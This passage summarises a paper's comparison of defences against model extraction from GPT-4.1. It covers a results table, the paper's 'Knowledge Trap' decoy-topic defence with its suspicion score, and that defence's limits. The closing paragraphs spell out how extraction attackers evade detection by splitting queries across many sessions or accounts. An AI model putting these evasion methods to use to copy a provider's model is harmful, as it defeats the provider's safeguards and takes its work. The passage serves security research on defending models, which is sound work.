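*Let Them Steal* does compare both kinds of defense by the same measure. The target is GPT-4.1, and the surrogate is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The measure is agreement, the share of test questions on which the two models give the same answer. The attacker can make 500 queries and uses the answers to earlier queries to choose new topics. The table shows agreement on a medical test, on a financial test, and on average over five tests in medicine, finance and law. The last column gives the reported impact on ordinary users.

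| Defense | Medical (MedQA) | Financial (FinQA) | Average of five | User impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 28.4% | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| Output perturbation | 58.1% | 33.7% | 42.6% | 2.1% |
| PRADA | 61.8% | 30.3% | 43.6% | 0.4% |
| HoneypotNet | 59.7% | 29.3% | 42.4% | 1.5% |
| Knowledge Trap | 54.1% | 25.7% | 37.8% | 0.0% |

Output perturbation and PRADA both do very little to prevent extraction. Perturbation lowers average agreement between the surrogate and the target by 1.4 points, and ordinary users lose more than that. PRADA, which here slows down the accounts it flags, lowers agreement by about half a point. On the financial test, perturbation raised agreement by 5 points. The perturbation follows a method that Orekondy and colleagues designed for class probabilities, so this is weak evidence about defenses made for text.

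Knowledge Trap, the paper's own defense, combines detection with altered answers. It gives each session a suspicion score based on prompt length, words such as "define" and "explain", and session length. Once the score passes a threshold, the service adds a remark to each answer, mentioning an obsolete or marginal topic such as the ancient theory of the four humours. An attacker whose software looks for new topics in the answers will ask about it. The reply is true but mentions more such topics, drawn from a prepared network of 1,500. In one run with 200 queries, the service flagged the attacker at the fifth query, and about 90% of the later queries asked about topics in the network.

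None of the 8,242 ordinary test questions triggered the trap. However, the score rises during a session, and one in twenty heavy legitimate users reached 0.57 or more, close to the threshold of 0.60. The formula also divides the length of the session by the attacker's total query budget, which a real provider wouldn't know. The smaller differences in the table call for caution, because a version that flagged attackers but added no remarks still lowered agreement on the medical test by 3.2 points, although it should have left nearly all the answers unchanged.

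The trap works best on attackers who follow up on what they read. In one comparison on the medical test, it lowered agreement by 7.8 points for these attackers and by 4.4 points for attackers who choose the prompts their surrogate is least sure about from a ready-made pool. It has almost no effect on attackers with a fixed list of prompts. It also weakens when an attacker divides the queries among several sessions. On the medical test, it lowers agreement by 8.2 points with one session, 3.9 with five and 1.1 with twenty, where the uncertainty is larger than the effect. An attacker needed about 500 accounts to evade HODA. Twenty sessions of 25 queries are enough to evade the trap, and an attacker can open these freely if the service treats every new conversation as a new session.
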